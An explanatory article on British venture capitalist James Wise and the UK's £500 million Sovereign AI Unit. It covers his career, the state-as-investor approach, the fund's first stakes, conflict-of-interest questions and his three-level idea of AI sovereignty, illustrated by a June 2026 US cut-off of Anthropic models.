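# James Wise's arguments for UK sovereign AI capability and national compute

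## James Wise and British AI policy before November 2025

James Wise is a British venture capitalist and a partner at the London firm Balderton Capital. Since November 2025 he has chaired the Sovereign AI Unit, a UK government fund of about £500 million for British AI companies. He argues that Britain needs enough AI capability of its own that nobody can switch it off from abroad, and that the state should achieve this by investing as a venture fund does. In *James Wise*, an Anglofuturism podcast episode from his time as chair, the hosts describe the job as getting the British state to behave more like an investor and less like "a grant machine". He rejects both a coordinated pause in AI development and the idea that Britain should build everything itself.

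Most of Wise's case for UK sovereign AI capability and national compute dates from 2026. Before he took the job, he had worked in start-up finance and written a book about self-employment. The policy he was to carry out already existed.

### Career

Wise grew up in Manchester, the son of a mechanic, and worked as a consultant at McKinsey before he joined Balderton in 2013. He became a partner in 2016. Venture capital firms such as Balderton buy shares in young companies that few banks would lend to. In an interview for the podcast Jimmy's Jobs of the Future, transcribed in Podchaser's *James Wise* (2023), Wise explained that a fund may back thirty companies in the belief that twenty-nine could fail, so the one that succeeds has to succeed enormously. The investor takes no security over the founder's home and waits a decade or longer for a return.

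Wise specialises in AI, energy and health, according to London Tech Week's 2026 biography, *James Wise*. His AI investments include Convergence and Prior Labs. Convergence built a web agent, a program that carries out tasks in a browser for the user. Wise wrote on Bluesky in March 2025 that more than 100,000 people had used it since January, and the American software company Salesforce later bought the business. Prior Labs makes a model that finds patterns in tables of data instead of text. Wise knew its founders before the company formally existed. According to Balderton, the German software group SAP announced in 2026 that it intended to buy Prior Labs.

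Sale to a bigger firm is a common way for a venture capital investment to succeed. Among the British companies Wise backed, the second-hand clothes marketplace Depop was sold to the American company Etsy, and the payments company GoCardless to its Dutch rival Mollie. The buyer's nationality matters little to a private fund but a good deal to a sovereign AI fund.

Wise also advised government before 2025 as a member of the Industrial Development Advisory Board. *James Wise*, a speaker biography from SXSW London, credits him with overseeing large investments in space, energy and data infrastructure in that role. On the podcast, he described the role more modestly, saying that the board advises on big applications for industrial support. He had noticed that large companies applied but most start-ups did not, because they had never heard of the board.

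### *Start-Up Century*

Bloomsbury published Wise's book, *Start-Up Century*, in November 2023. It argues that firms are now declining as employers, as farms and then factories did. For decades, the corporate career was the basis of employment in rich countries, and governments tied pensions and much of the welfare state to it. Wise argues that this career is disappearing for a growing number of people, who will work for themselves or in very small companies. Kellblog's review, *Startup Century*, stresses that he treats this change as already under way, for better and worse, and asks what policy should do about it. Wise calls the result "everyday-everyone entrepreneurship", in which people own a meaningful part of what they produce, earn in proportion to its success, direct their own work most of the time, and choose how to solve a problem and with whom.

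Technology drives the change by cutting costs. Economists have long held that firms exist because employing people is cheaper than buying each task separately on the open market. Wise draws on that theory and argues that new technology has undermined it. Publishers Weekly's review of *Start-Up Century* highlights his example of a lawyer who quit her job and built a profitable website for do-it-yourself wills for a little under £1,000. On the podcast, he gave the example of PhotoRoom, a photography app in Balderton's portfolio that uses generative AI to let someone selling shoes online make edits that had once taken perhaps five years' practice with professional software.

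Wise worried that the state has nobody to bargain with in such an economy. Employers collect pension contributions and payroll taxes, and in return they expect educated workers and decent infrastructure. A self-employed person can choose to save for a pension, but no employer enrols them in one. Wise asked who would negotiate the next settlement if a fifth of the workforce were in that position. The book ends with an "Entrepreneur's Manifesto" of sixteen policies, grouped under the headings finding work, fair work and fulfilling work. They include teaching digital skills, paying unemployed people who try to start a business, and lending to small business owners who want to expand.

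The boldest of these proposals would let 18-year-olds borrow £40,000 to found a company as an alternative to a student loan. Charlie Conchie reports it in *Why London shouldn’t chase Silicon Valley in the global tech race*, a July 2024 interview with Wise for the newspaper City A.M. The comparison with student loans has some force, because the British state already lends teenagers large sums against their future earnings and writes off what they have not repaid after a set number of years.

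The main difficulty with the scheme is what happens when a company fails. If the founder must repay the loan out of later wages, the scheme leaves many 18-year-olds with a debt and no degree. If the loan is "no-recourse", meaning that the lender cannot pursue the borrower personally, the state bears losses like a venture investor's but does not share in the gains. Thirty such loans cost £1.2 million. At the odds Wise gave for venture capital, only one of the thirty borrowers might repay, and the state would get back just £40,000 and interest, however large that company grew. Ordinary small businesses fail less often than that, so the losses would be lower, but the state's return would still be capped. The fund Wise now chairs avoids this cap by buying shares, which can keep rising in value as a company grows.

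The Publishers Weekly reviewer was not persuaded by the book as a whole. Wise concedes that most entrepreneurs' day-to-day finances are insecure, and the reviewer doubted that government help could fix this well enough for self-employment to replace steady jobs. The reviewer also asked who would work for the entrepreneurs' companies if everyone is an entrepreneur. That question challenges the book's subtitle, *Why We're All Becoming Entrepreneurs*, more than its policies, because a pension system built around employers fails the self-employed whether they are a fifth of the workforce or all of it.

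### Competing with Silicon Valley

City A.M. published the interview on the day of the 2024 general election. It arose from Wise's quarrel with a friend, Tom Blomfield, the founder of the online bank Monzo. Blomfield had moved to San Francisco and complained that ambitious Britons would rather join a consultancy or a hedge fund than start a company. Wise told Conchie that this was "rubbish" and out of date. Venture investors had put £132 billion into British technology companies over the previous decade, according to the data firm PitchBook, and 43 of those companies had reached a value above $1 billion.

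Wise advised Britain to stop comparing itself with California. He argued that the country would not replicate German manufacturing or Taiwan's skill at making advanced chips, and should focus on what it already did well. He thought people who wanted "the next Google" were overlooking the chip designer Arm, which he called bigger than Intel, and the online bank Revolut. These examples are better evidence of British talent than of British control. Arm has its headquarters in Cambridge, but by then the Japanese group SoftBank owned most of it and its shares traded in New York.

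Wise said that British venture capital had succeeded mainly on international capital, because Britain had "handicapped" its own pension funds from investing at home. He opposed Labour's plan to raise tax on fund managers' profits partly because he feared it would drive that capital away. He recommended specialisation in 2024 and again in his later case for sovereignty, but the 2024 recommendation did not yet address who would own the results.

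Wise said little about compute or sovereignty before his appointment, and his few remarks did not address how much computing power the state should own. He told the podcast in 2023 that compute, energy and robotics were getting cheaper, and that this was good for founders. In November 2024 he recommended an article by the investor Ian Hogarth on how Europe might build a trillion-dollar technology company, and described Europe's current relevance as "low/no". In March 2025 he shared an analysis of robotics supply chains and agreed that bringing production closer to home mattered in that case.

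He had a clearer position on regulation. Just before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, he said on the podcast that the real danger was governments passing rules too early and locking out everyone except the biggest companies, not "the Terminator turning up next week". If legislators had written laws for the internet in 1997, he said, people would still be using Internet Explorer. Balderton then hosted a hackathon in London with Anthropic, one of the biggest AI companies. His later opposition to a pause grew out of the same worry about competition.

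### Compute and the AI stack

At the top end of AI, technology has become more expensive and power more concentrated, the reverse of what *Start-Up Century* describes. The reason is compute, the processing power that AI needs, which comes mostly from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) in large data centres. Developers use compute both to train a model and to run the trained model to get answers, which is called inference. An app developer can rent a finished model for pennies, but training one that competes with the best costs a fortune.

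The companies that do so, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. Much of their computing power comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out data-centre capacity. Policy writers call the whole arrangement the AI stack, which runs from energy at the bottom through chips, data centres, cloud services and models to applications at the top. A British start-up selling an AI tool to hospitals may depend on an American lab's model, running in an American company's cloud, on chips designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan. Nvidia alone has about 80% of the market for AI chips. A supplier at any of these layers could raise its price or cut off access, and the start-up would have little recourse.

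### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The British government gave its answer in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, ten months before Wise's appointment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write the strategy. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at critical layers of the stack. He used reasoning familiar in venture capital to justify the expense, describing it as an asymmetric bet because underinvesting looked much riskier than overinvesting.

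Clifford divided the country's compute supply into three parts by who controls it, but gave no formula for their proportions. Sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates, would "almost certainly be the smallest component". It was for research on national priorities, academics and start-ups that need to train models, and keeping critical services running when the market fails. Private companies would own and run most of the data centres on British soil, which he called domestic compute. Agreements with friendly countries would supply some more from abroad.

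Clifford did set a target for the sovereign part, recommending that the UK expand its AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least twentyfold by 2030. AIRR is the country's network of publicly funded AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. He argued that the expansion would not take twenty times the money, since chips improve every year, and that Britain had to "run to stand still" because everyone else's needs were growing too. He also warned against spreading compute thinly, and wanted programme directors with the freedom to give large amounts of it to a few projects.

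Ministers accepted the target the same day. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), they promised a new supercomputer that would at least double the AIRR's capacity as a start. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026) puts British AI compute capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a goal of 420 for 2030. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) The goal is therefore a twentyfold increase from the 2025 level, which was already about ten times the 2024 level. The government has committed £2 billion to it.

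The government sought to attract private data centres through AI Growth Zones, areas where it offers faster planning approval and better access to electricity. The first was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and with plans to reach 500.

Clifford's last recommendation was a new body, UK Sovereign AI. Capacity's *UK Gov launches ambitious plan to make UK 'irresistible' to AI firms* described it at the time as a government-backed research lab that would work with the private sector. Ministers agreed to set up a "function" to support national champions at the frontier. They said it might offer space in the Growth Zones, public data sets, help moving talented people to Britain, and introductions to the national security community, but did not list buying shares. By the autumn the function had become the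 Sovereign AI Unit, with a budget of up to £500 million, and the UK government made compute one of its priority areas in a policy paper on computing infrastructure.

Nobody had settled what being "sovereign" would require. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a report from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, defined AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. That was a lot to achieve with £500 million. Meanwhile, the government was signing investment agreements with large American technology companies, including a compute deal with Nvidia. In October, Aleks Turobov warned in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025) that Britain risked depending too heavily on these companies and accepting foreign technology on foreign terms, and he called for more domestic capacity.

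### The appointment

Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, named Wise as chair of the unit on 20 November 2025. The UK government's announcement, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, came a week before the Budget. It also included a fourth Growth Zone, in South Wales, with £10 billion of investment, although the trade body techUK pointed out that the government had not yet fully secured an investor. The government opened the process for spending up to £250 million on compute for researchers and start-ups, and offered up to £100 million as a first customer for British AI chips. Blomfield, whose view of British ambition Wise had called rubbish, became one of the government's AI ambassadors.

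The unit's "almost £500 million" was about a twentieth of the sum announced for South Wales alone. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in a letter to a House of Lords committee that the unit would become "the go-to fund" for promising British start-ups and growing companies (*New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, 2025). In his own statement, Wise described it as a new type of government fund, due to launch in 2026. He wanted it to be the first choice for founders building essential parts of Britain's AI infrastructure and economy, and to make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer".

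## The state as venture investor: November 2025 to May 2026

Wise's promise of a return for the taxpayer reflected a complaint about who profits from British technology. Britain's venture scene, in his words, "feeds promising companies to the US". He made the argument most fully in the Anglofuturism episode. British founders start good companies, he argued, but when one needs hundreds of millions of pounds, hardly any British institution can supply the money. Foreign investors supply it instead and take a large part of the company's shares. Later the company lists on a foreign stock exchange, because London's is faltering, or a foreign company buys it, and most of the profit goes abroad.

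*Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, also places the gap at the growth stage, "where domestic capital runs thin", rather than in funding for new companies. British AI companies do not lack investors overall. They raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than £3 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to government figures in Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). Wise objects to who those investors are, and therefore who owns the companies.

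### Pension funds and the fee cap

In most rich countries, pension funds would be the obvious domestic owners. Wise says that Canadian, Danish and American investors have shared in the gains of successful British companies while very few Britons have, because the rules drove British pension funds out of shares. He blames a well-intended cap on fees, which he says treated venture investors like hedge funds, even though a venture investor spends a decade helping to build a company from a seat on its board and a hedge fund presses a button to buy a share.

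He appears to mean the cap on workplace pension charges that Britain introduced in 2015. It applies to the default fund, where most workers leave their money, in defined-contribution schemes, in which each worker builds up a personal pot. The provider may charge no more than 0.75% of the pot a year. A venture fund typically charges about 2% a year and keeps a fifth of the profits.

The annual fee alone would fit under the cap, since a provider that put 5% of each pot into venture capital would spend only 0.1 of the permitted 0.75 percentage points on it. The share of profits was harder to fit, because a very good year could push the total over the limit. Providers also compete for employers' business on price, so many charge well below the cap and have little room for an expensive investment. In 2023 the government exempted performance fees that meet certain conditions from the cap. The cap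 therefore explains less about pension funds' behaviour in 2026 than it did in 2016.

Wise's best example does not fit his explanation either. A coal miners' pension fund and a supermarket workers' pension fund each put one or two per cent into an early fund of his, as a final investment before winding down. They shared in the rise of Revolut, GoCardless and Depop, and Wise says their members gained thousands of pounds, maybe tens of thousands. But the coal industry's schemes are defined-benefit schemes, which promise a set pension, and the 0.75% cap has never applied to schemes of that kind. They left the stock market mainly because they closed to new members, their existing members aged, and accounting and solvency rules favoured bonds.

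The sums are also rather high. If a member's share of the scheme was worth £100,000 and the scheme invested 2% of it with Wise, that £2,000 had to grow sixfold to produce a gain of £10,000. A fund that held Revolut early might have achieved that return, but few venture funds do. A defined-benefit scheme also uses investment gains to secure the pensions it has already promised, and members receive more only if the scheme shares out a surplus.

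Wise has good grounds for saying that British savers missed most of these gains, but the fee cap is only part of the reason. A state fund works around the problem without solving it, since taxpayers own a small piece of each company the state backs whether or not their pension funds invest.

### Shares instead of grants

The fund buys shares in young companies alongside private investors on commercial terms. The taxpayer loses the money if a company fails and holds a valuable stake if it succeeds. Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, likened the taxpayer to a limited partner, an outside investor who supplies a venture fund's money and lets its managers choose the companies. Wise wrote on his blog in February that the fund was "not a grant-making institution" and that the taxpayer "should be rewarded for taking a risk".

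Wise does not seem to choose the companies himself. In two written answers to Parliament in May, the AI minister explained how the fund makes its investments. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, said it invests through British Technology Investments, a company owned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). An independent investment committee makes the vast majority of decisions, and the company's board may decide exceptional cases. An MP had asked what part the chair would play in approving investments, and Narayan's answer mentioned no role for him. Narayan added that the fund's managing partner, a civil servant, chairs the committee, while ministers set the mission, budget and risk appetite.

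Wise's post as "Sovereign AI Champion" requires ten days a year and runs from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026, according to a list of ministerial appointments (Murray, 2025, in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

The fund also offers help that a private investor cannot. In *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the UK government promised companies receiving investment a visa decision within one working day, with the first ten visas for research staff free. Start-ups can also apply for time on public supercomputers. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, told the launch audience that the fund will pay the legal fees of foreign start-ups that want to become UK companies.

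Government can also be a customer. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme that sets aside up to £100 million for contracts with small AI companies. The companies compete to solve problems that public bodies have chosen, such as raising productivity in the National Health Service (NHS) or running AI on military equipment in the field, and they keep the intellectual property. Such a contract may be worth more to a young company than the investment, because it brings in revenue without requiring the founders to give up any shares.

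Companies that receive only computing time do not give the state shares in return. The fund has instead asked several of them for a right of first refusal, which lets it invest in later funding before others can. Kendall counted five of these deals at the launch. The fund must still pay for any shares it buys, and unless the contract sets a lower price, the taxpayer gets no discount for the computing time already provided.

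The fund hopes its backing will attract private money. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) cites a programme run by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, in which £100 million of public grants "leveraged" more than £1.25 billion of private investment. Some of that investment might have come without the grants, because investors and grant-makers tend to like the same companies, and the figure does not show how much.

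### How much money there is for shares

Published accounts differ on the size of the fund's cheques. Sovereign AI's home page, *Backing British AI Startups*, gives £1 million to £10 million, which government press notices call the typical range. The page's search-engine description gives £1 million to £20 million, and Boardwave reported a cap of £20 million. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* put the general range at £5 million to £10 million. The normal range is probably £1 million to £10 million, with a ceiling of £20 million for exceptional cases.

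It is less clear how many such cheques the fund can write, because at the launch the government also announced a "£282 million offer" to support research and development without explaining whether this was part of the £500 million. In January the government said that up to £500 million would "invest in and support" AI companies, as quoted by TechRound, which suggests a single budget for investments and grants. *From strategy to spend* (2026), by the law firm CMS, also places the first research grants within the unit's £500 million. But the fund now describes its grant programme as sitting "alongside our fund", which suggests separate budgets.

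If the £282 million comes out of the £500 million, £218 million is left for shares, enough for about 21 investments of £10 million. If it is extra, the full £500 million could fund 50. The £282 million probably includes the £100 million for government contracts. Most of the remainder may be for a larger grant programme of up to $215 million (about £160 million), which the US International Trade Administration expected later in the year (*UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, 2026).

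Much of the support does not involve buying shares. In his February post, Wise justified the commercial approach partly on the grounds that Innovate UK and others already had well-funded research programmes. Two months later, his organisation was also offering research grants.

### The first three stakes

Kendall launched the fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British self-driving car company. She announced its first investment, in Callosum, along with computing time for six other start-ups. Two Cambridge PhDs, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, founded Callosum to write software that lets different kinds of AI chip work together. If the software works, customers will depend less on any single chip maker, so of the three stakes, this one most closely fits Wise's worry about the UK being cut off. The government did not disclose how much it invested in Callosum.

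Eleven days later, the fund backed Ineffable Intelligence. Its founder, David Silver, led research on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and helped build AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Ineffable wants to build AI that learns from its own trial and error instead of from human writing. It raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major fundraising). Muvija M reported for Reuters that the American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, which valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion.

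The British Business Bank, the state's development bank, invested $20 million in Ineffable. The fund invested a separate sum, which the UK government treated as commercially sensitive in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. If the fund paid £10 million, the top of its usual range, it would have bought about a quarter of one per cent of the company. If Ineffable grew tenfold, that stake could be worth £100 million, an excellent return, but it would still give the state almost no say over where Ineffable moves or who buys it.

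The third investment, on 12 May, was in Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines with AI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, founded it to build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion round led by the American firm Thrive Capital, with money from Google's parent company Alphabet and from state-owned investors in Abu Dhabi and Singapore. The government again did not disclose how much it invested. An investment of £10 million would have been well under 1% of the round.

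### Why health care

The fund has five priority areas: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and the testing and assurance of AI systems. It wants to concentrate money where Britain is already strong and a government backer could be decisive, according to its strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026).

Wise expects the public to feel the gains most clearly in health care. He told the Anglofuturism hosts that most of medicine so far had been "getting better at guessing", and that AI now offers the best predictive model of human health ever built. Doctors could use it to match a drug to an individual patient's cancer. He regards the NHS as Britain's great asset here, calling it the largest workforce in the world with a single goal. He conceded that Britain has no Nvidia, but said it could produce the next AstraZeneca.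 He complained that political parties polling in double digits want to keep AI out of the NHS, which he compared to throwing out the calculators and the blood tests.

On its home page, the fund makes a more specific case, citing Britain's health data on a whole population, connected networks for clinical trials, established regulator and one dominant health system. A company could in principle train a model, test a drug and sell the product in one country, which is much harder in America, where many insurers and hospital chains hold the records. But the data is hard to access, and the fund promises only to work with other public bodies to "identify and unlock" it.

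NHS patients can benefit from an American or Swiss company's AI-designed drug without the state owning part of the company, provided the NHS can afford the drug. Ownership affects who receives the profits and possibly where the scientists work. Wise's health argument is therefore a strong case for using AI in the NHS but a weaker one for the fund.

### Critics of the fund

The fund drew criticism in its first weeks, and in May Sifted released a podcast episode titled *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*. Some critics want the state to stay out of venture capital, and others think £500 million is far too little to matter. Wise told the Anglofuturism hosts that both groups were partly right, and that the shortage of British capital was the deeper problem.

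The case against state investment is easiest to make with Ineffable. Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google were all willing to invest, and a company that can raise $1.1 billion hardly needs a few million pounds from the taxpayer. The taxpayer might still make money on the shares, which is what Wise wants. But if the aim is to change what happens to the company, Callosum looks like the better choice, because its founders are far less famous and may find private money harder to raise.

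Wise himself compared the fund with the $65 billion that Anthropic had just raised in a single round, about 96 times the size of the entire fund. He said that no British institution could have written that cheque. Travers Smith compared the fund with the European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, which will have €5 billion and make investments of €100 million or more. At the April launch, Tech.eu reported, Wise argued that a cheque of a few million can change the course of a young company. When founders need larger rounds, he said, the fund will introduce them to "the best investors in the world" and give them a hotline to the British Business Bank.

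This is a fair defence of small cheques, but it does not answer his original complaint. Many of the world's best investors are American. A fund that helps more British companies through their early years and then introduces them to Sequoia may end up sending more of them to the US. Travers Smith pointed out that the fund does not require the companies it backs to stay in Britain. The firm thought this was probably right, since compulsion rarely produces the best companies. But without such a requirement, Britain may keep only the taxpayer's small shareholding.

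Other venture investors predicted that a government fund would be slow and bureaucratic. Wise replied at the launch with a joke based on a hit song by the British singer Craig David, saying that the team had met a company's founders on Monday, done its due diligence on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and taken the founders out to celebrate on Thursday. The fund made three share purchases in under a month, which supports his claim that it can move quickly. But one day is very little time to check a company before spending public money on it, and it will take years to learn whether the fund chose well. Private venture capitalists work that fast too, but their investors have agreed to the risk.

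Ed Vaizey, a former technology minister, thought the fund was a great idea and Wise was "brilliant", but he objected to yet another public body. In *How many government AI initiatives is too many?*, Vaizey (2026) counted at least five public bodies that invest in AI companies: the fund, Innovate UK, the British Business Bank, the National Wealth Fund and the research agency ARIA. He asked why ministers had not given the money to one of the others. Wise's February post contains a partial answer, since Innovate UK and ARIA mainly pay for research, while the fund buys shares. The British Business Bank is harder to distinguish from the fund because, although it usually invests in other people's venture funds, it also buys shares directly. Both bought shares in Ineffable in the same funding round.

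The Isomorphic investment raised a different objection. The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab's $2.1bn* contrasted the fund's stated interest in young companies with a very large funding round for a laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The fund's rules allow "growth" investments, and Sovereign AI (2026) justified this one by describing Isomorphic as "built and anchored in the UK".

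Wise has defended foreign ownership of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He told the Anglofuturism hosts that the sale was not simply a loss, because the team stayed in London, its staff paid British income tax, and Alphabet spent billions building the laboratory there. The same could be true of Isomorphic. But if Alphabet's money already keeps the scientists in London, the state's money is not needed to keep them there, and a minority stake does not stop Alphabet from moving them elsewhere later.

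### Conflicts of interest

TechRound reported that Wise remained a partner at Balderton when he became chair. Balderton invests in the kind of company that the fund backs, so its partners could benefit if the fund supported one of their companies, or if they learned early which start-ups were raising money and on what terms. Balderton was not among the investors named in the Ineffable and Isomorphic announcements.

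The investment committee is a real safeguard because it keeps the formal decision away from Wise, but it does not stop him from having the information. At the launch, he described the four-day deal as something "we" had done, from the first meeting to the decision, although he may have been speaking for his team.

DSIT (2024) requires its appointees to declare any private interests that conflict with their public duties, or might appear to, and keeps a register for people whom ministers appoint directly, as they did Wise. Ian Hogarth, the investor whose article on trillion-dollar companies Wise had recommended, is a close precedent. When Hogarth chaired the UK government's AI Safety Institute, it published a list of his companies and the terms he had agreed with the department's top civil servant, which included limits on the investments he could hold. No such list or terms for Wise appear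 to be public. He may well have agreed terms privately, but outsiders cannot check which companies he should avoid.

The managing partner's interests have drawn more scrutiny. Suzanne Ashman took the job in May 2026 after a decade in venture capital, most recently at the London firms LocalGlobe and Latitude. She is the daughter-in-law of Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and an MP asked whether connections had influenced the choice. Narayan replied that Ashman had won a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers played no part. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) adds that she stands aside from any decision that touches her interests, but does not list those interests.

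On 4 December, the news site The Nerve published details from a declaration that the department had emailed to it by mistake. The department had refused the site's request for the information on grounds of cost, but attached the declaration to the refusal. Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, reported that Ashman is entitled to a share of the profits of 17 investment vehicles set up by her former employers. She stands to gain from three companies that the fund has backed, in one case through shares she bought herself. The rules allow these holdings as long as she took no part in the fund's decisions on those companies.

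## Neither a pause nor self-sufficiency: Wise's idea of sovereignty in 2026

Whether small shareholdings in AI companies make Britain any more sovereign depends on what the word means. On 9 March, *Why I'm all in on a UK sovereign inference stack* (Fleetwood, 2026) quoted a statement in which Wise said Britain should keep using the best infrastructure and tools in the world, contribute to them and help shape them. He defined sovereignty partly by rejecting two other views: that countries should work together to pause AI development, and that each country must own every part of the stack, "from electron to token". (A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model produces at each step.) He called both options "technologically untenable, and economic and cultural dead-ends".

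Wise gave no reasons in that passage, and he did not address the obvious difficulty that a country using the best tools from anywhere depends on whoever supplies them. Fleetwood agreed with Wise about the two dead ends but thought it "dangerous to assume that we will retain priority access" to American technology.

### Three levels

Wise went further in the Anglofuturism episode. The hosts' written summary sets out three levels of sovereignty, mostly in their words rather than his. The lowest is resilience, meaning that nobody can turn off Britain's chips overnight. This requires three or four suppliers, but the chips don't all have to be made in Britain. The second level is economic sovereignty, in which Britain and ordinary Britons receive some of the profits from AI. The highest is a "full-stack" version, with a British flag on the building and the whole system complying with British law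 and regulation.

The summary describes the top level in terms of British legal control rather than British manufacture, although the level sounds like the national ownership that Wise rejects. A British company's data centre in Bristol might qualify even if it were filled with Nvidia chips. An American company's data centre next door probably would not, because American law can compel the company to hand over data it stores abroad.

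A country can have one level without the others. If British pension funds owned a tenth of OpenAI, savers would share in the profits, but the US government could still cut Britain off. Four reliable foreign suppliers would keep the country's AI running, but all the profits would go abroad. The fund's shareholdings mainly serve the economic level. Wise's short definition of sovereignty, "having enough power to mean no one can turn you off", is about resilience.

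### Why Britain cannot build everything

Wise told the hosts that building the whole stack at home would be "beyond a Manhattan project" and "would make Bletchley Park look like a weekend crossword". According to the summary, he said that producing a single token from a GPT model draws on something like 35 countries. That number depends on how far back one traces the supply chain. His argument depends only on there being a few suppliers that nobody can replace, and he named two.

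One is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Its most advanced machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light, which mirrors focus onto a silicon wafer. No other company sells such a machine. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) gives the best evidence for Wise's point. China launched a plan for industrial self-reliance in 2015 and has spent enormous sums on chips, yet its companies remain several generations behind in this technology. Britain has far less money and a much smaller home market than China.

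Wise's other example is quartz from North Carolina. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, because impurities in the crucible would spoil the crystal. Two companies mine this quartz around Spruce Pine, so the summary's "one mine" is a slight simplification. Hurricane Helene stopped work at both in September 2024.

Wise also used the example of Arm, whose chip designs are among the best in the world but which cannot make a chip alone. It licenses the designs to other companies, which mostly pay factories in Asia to make the chips. Even the United States depends on Taiwan's chip factories, as Brookings pointed out in an essay on whether Europe could build its own stack.

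This is a convincing case against self-sufficiency, but American officials make it too, and they have an interest in the answer. In *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, consensusdrift reports that Jacob Helberg at the State Department calls owning the whole stack a fantasy for almost every country. Helberg says most national champions would be too small, and most sovereign clouds would cost more and do less than the services they replaced. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is more sympathetic to countries that want local control, but consensusdrift notes that he does not say whether the United States will keep the technology available. The supply-chain argument proves that Britain must depend on other countries without establishing that they will go on supplying it.

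### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched only days before. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It included Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company said in a statement published by LBC. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

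Anthropic said the US government cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern, according to Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order* (2026). The concern was probably hacking. LBC reported that experts had warned that Mythos models in the wrong hands could greatly speed up attacks on banks and other organisations with old, complicated computer systems. Anthropic replied that it had worked with the government on safety before the launch, and that rival companies' models could find similar minor bugs.

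The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. The interruption lasted nearly three weeks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to selected US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday.

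Andy Hazell (2026), who works at the Bristol centre that runs the Isambard-AI supercomputer, wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that British companies had already started building on Fable 5. He thought this single event captured the entire case for sovereign AI. The immediate damage was probably modest, because the order named only two new models and customers could go back to older ones. A hospital or bank that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have been in much more trouble.

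There is no evidence that Wise's podcast remarks about being turned off were a response to the ban, although they sound like one. The hosts' summary mentions Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May, but not the cut-off. The episode could date from just before 12 June or some weeks after.

### Three or four suppliers

Having several suppliers protects a country well if one company goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has a fire, but poorly against a government with power over all of them. Suppose each of four suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent. The chance that all four fail that year is 0.05 to the fourth power, or about one in 160,000. But if all four are American, and there is a 5% chance that the US government orders them to stop serving foreigners, the chance of losing them all is at least 5%.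 That would still be true if the country added another thirty American suppliers.

A wider restriction was a real danger in June. DW reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A British company that had arranged to use both Anthropic and OpenAI could have been unable to use the newest models from either.

The summary also applies Wise's standard to chips, where a cut-off takes effect more slowly than it does for models. A chip in a British data centre keeps running after an export ban, so the shortage begins only when the country needs more chips or replacements. If a model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can withdraw access the same evening. Callosum's software for using different chips together would help if Nvidia failed. It would help much less if the US government stopped exports by Nvidia and its American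 rivals together, because the main designers of AI chips outside China are all American.

A better standard would count governments as well as companies. That standard leaves few choices at the model layer. The United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported in Fortune (2026). Cohere in Toronto and Mistral in Paris are among the few prominent companies building large models elsewhere. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers, though he has a commercial interest in selling them an alternative.

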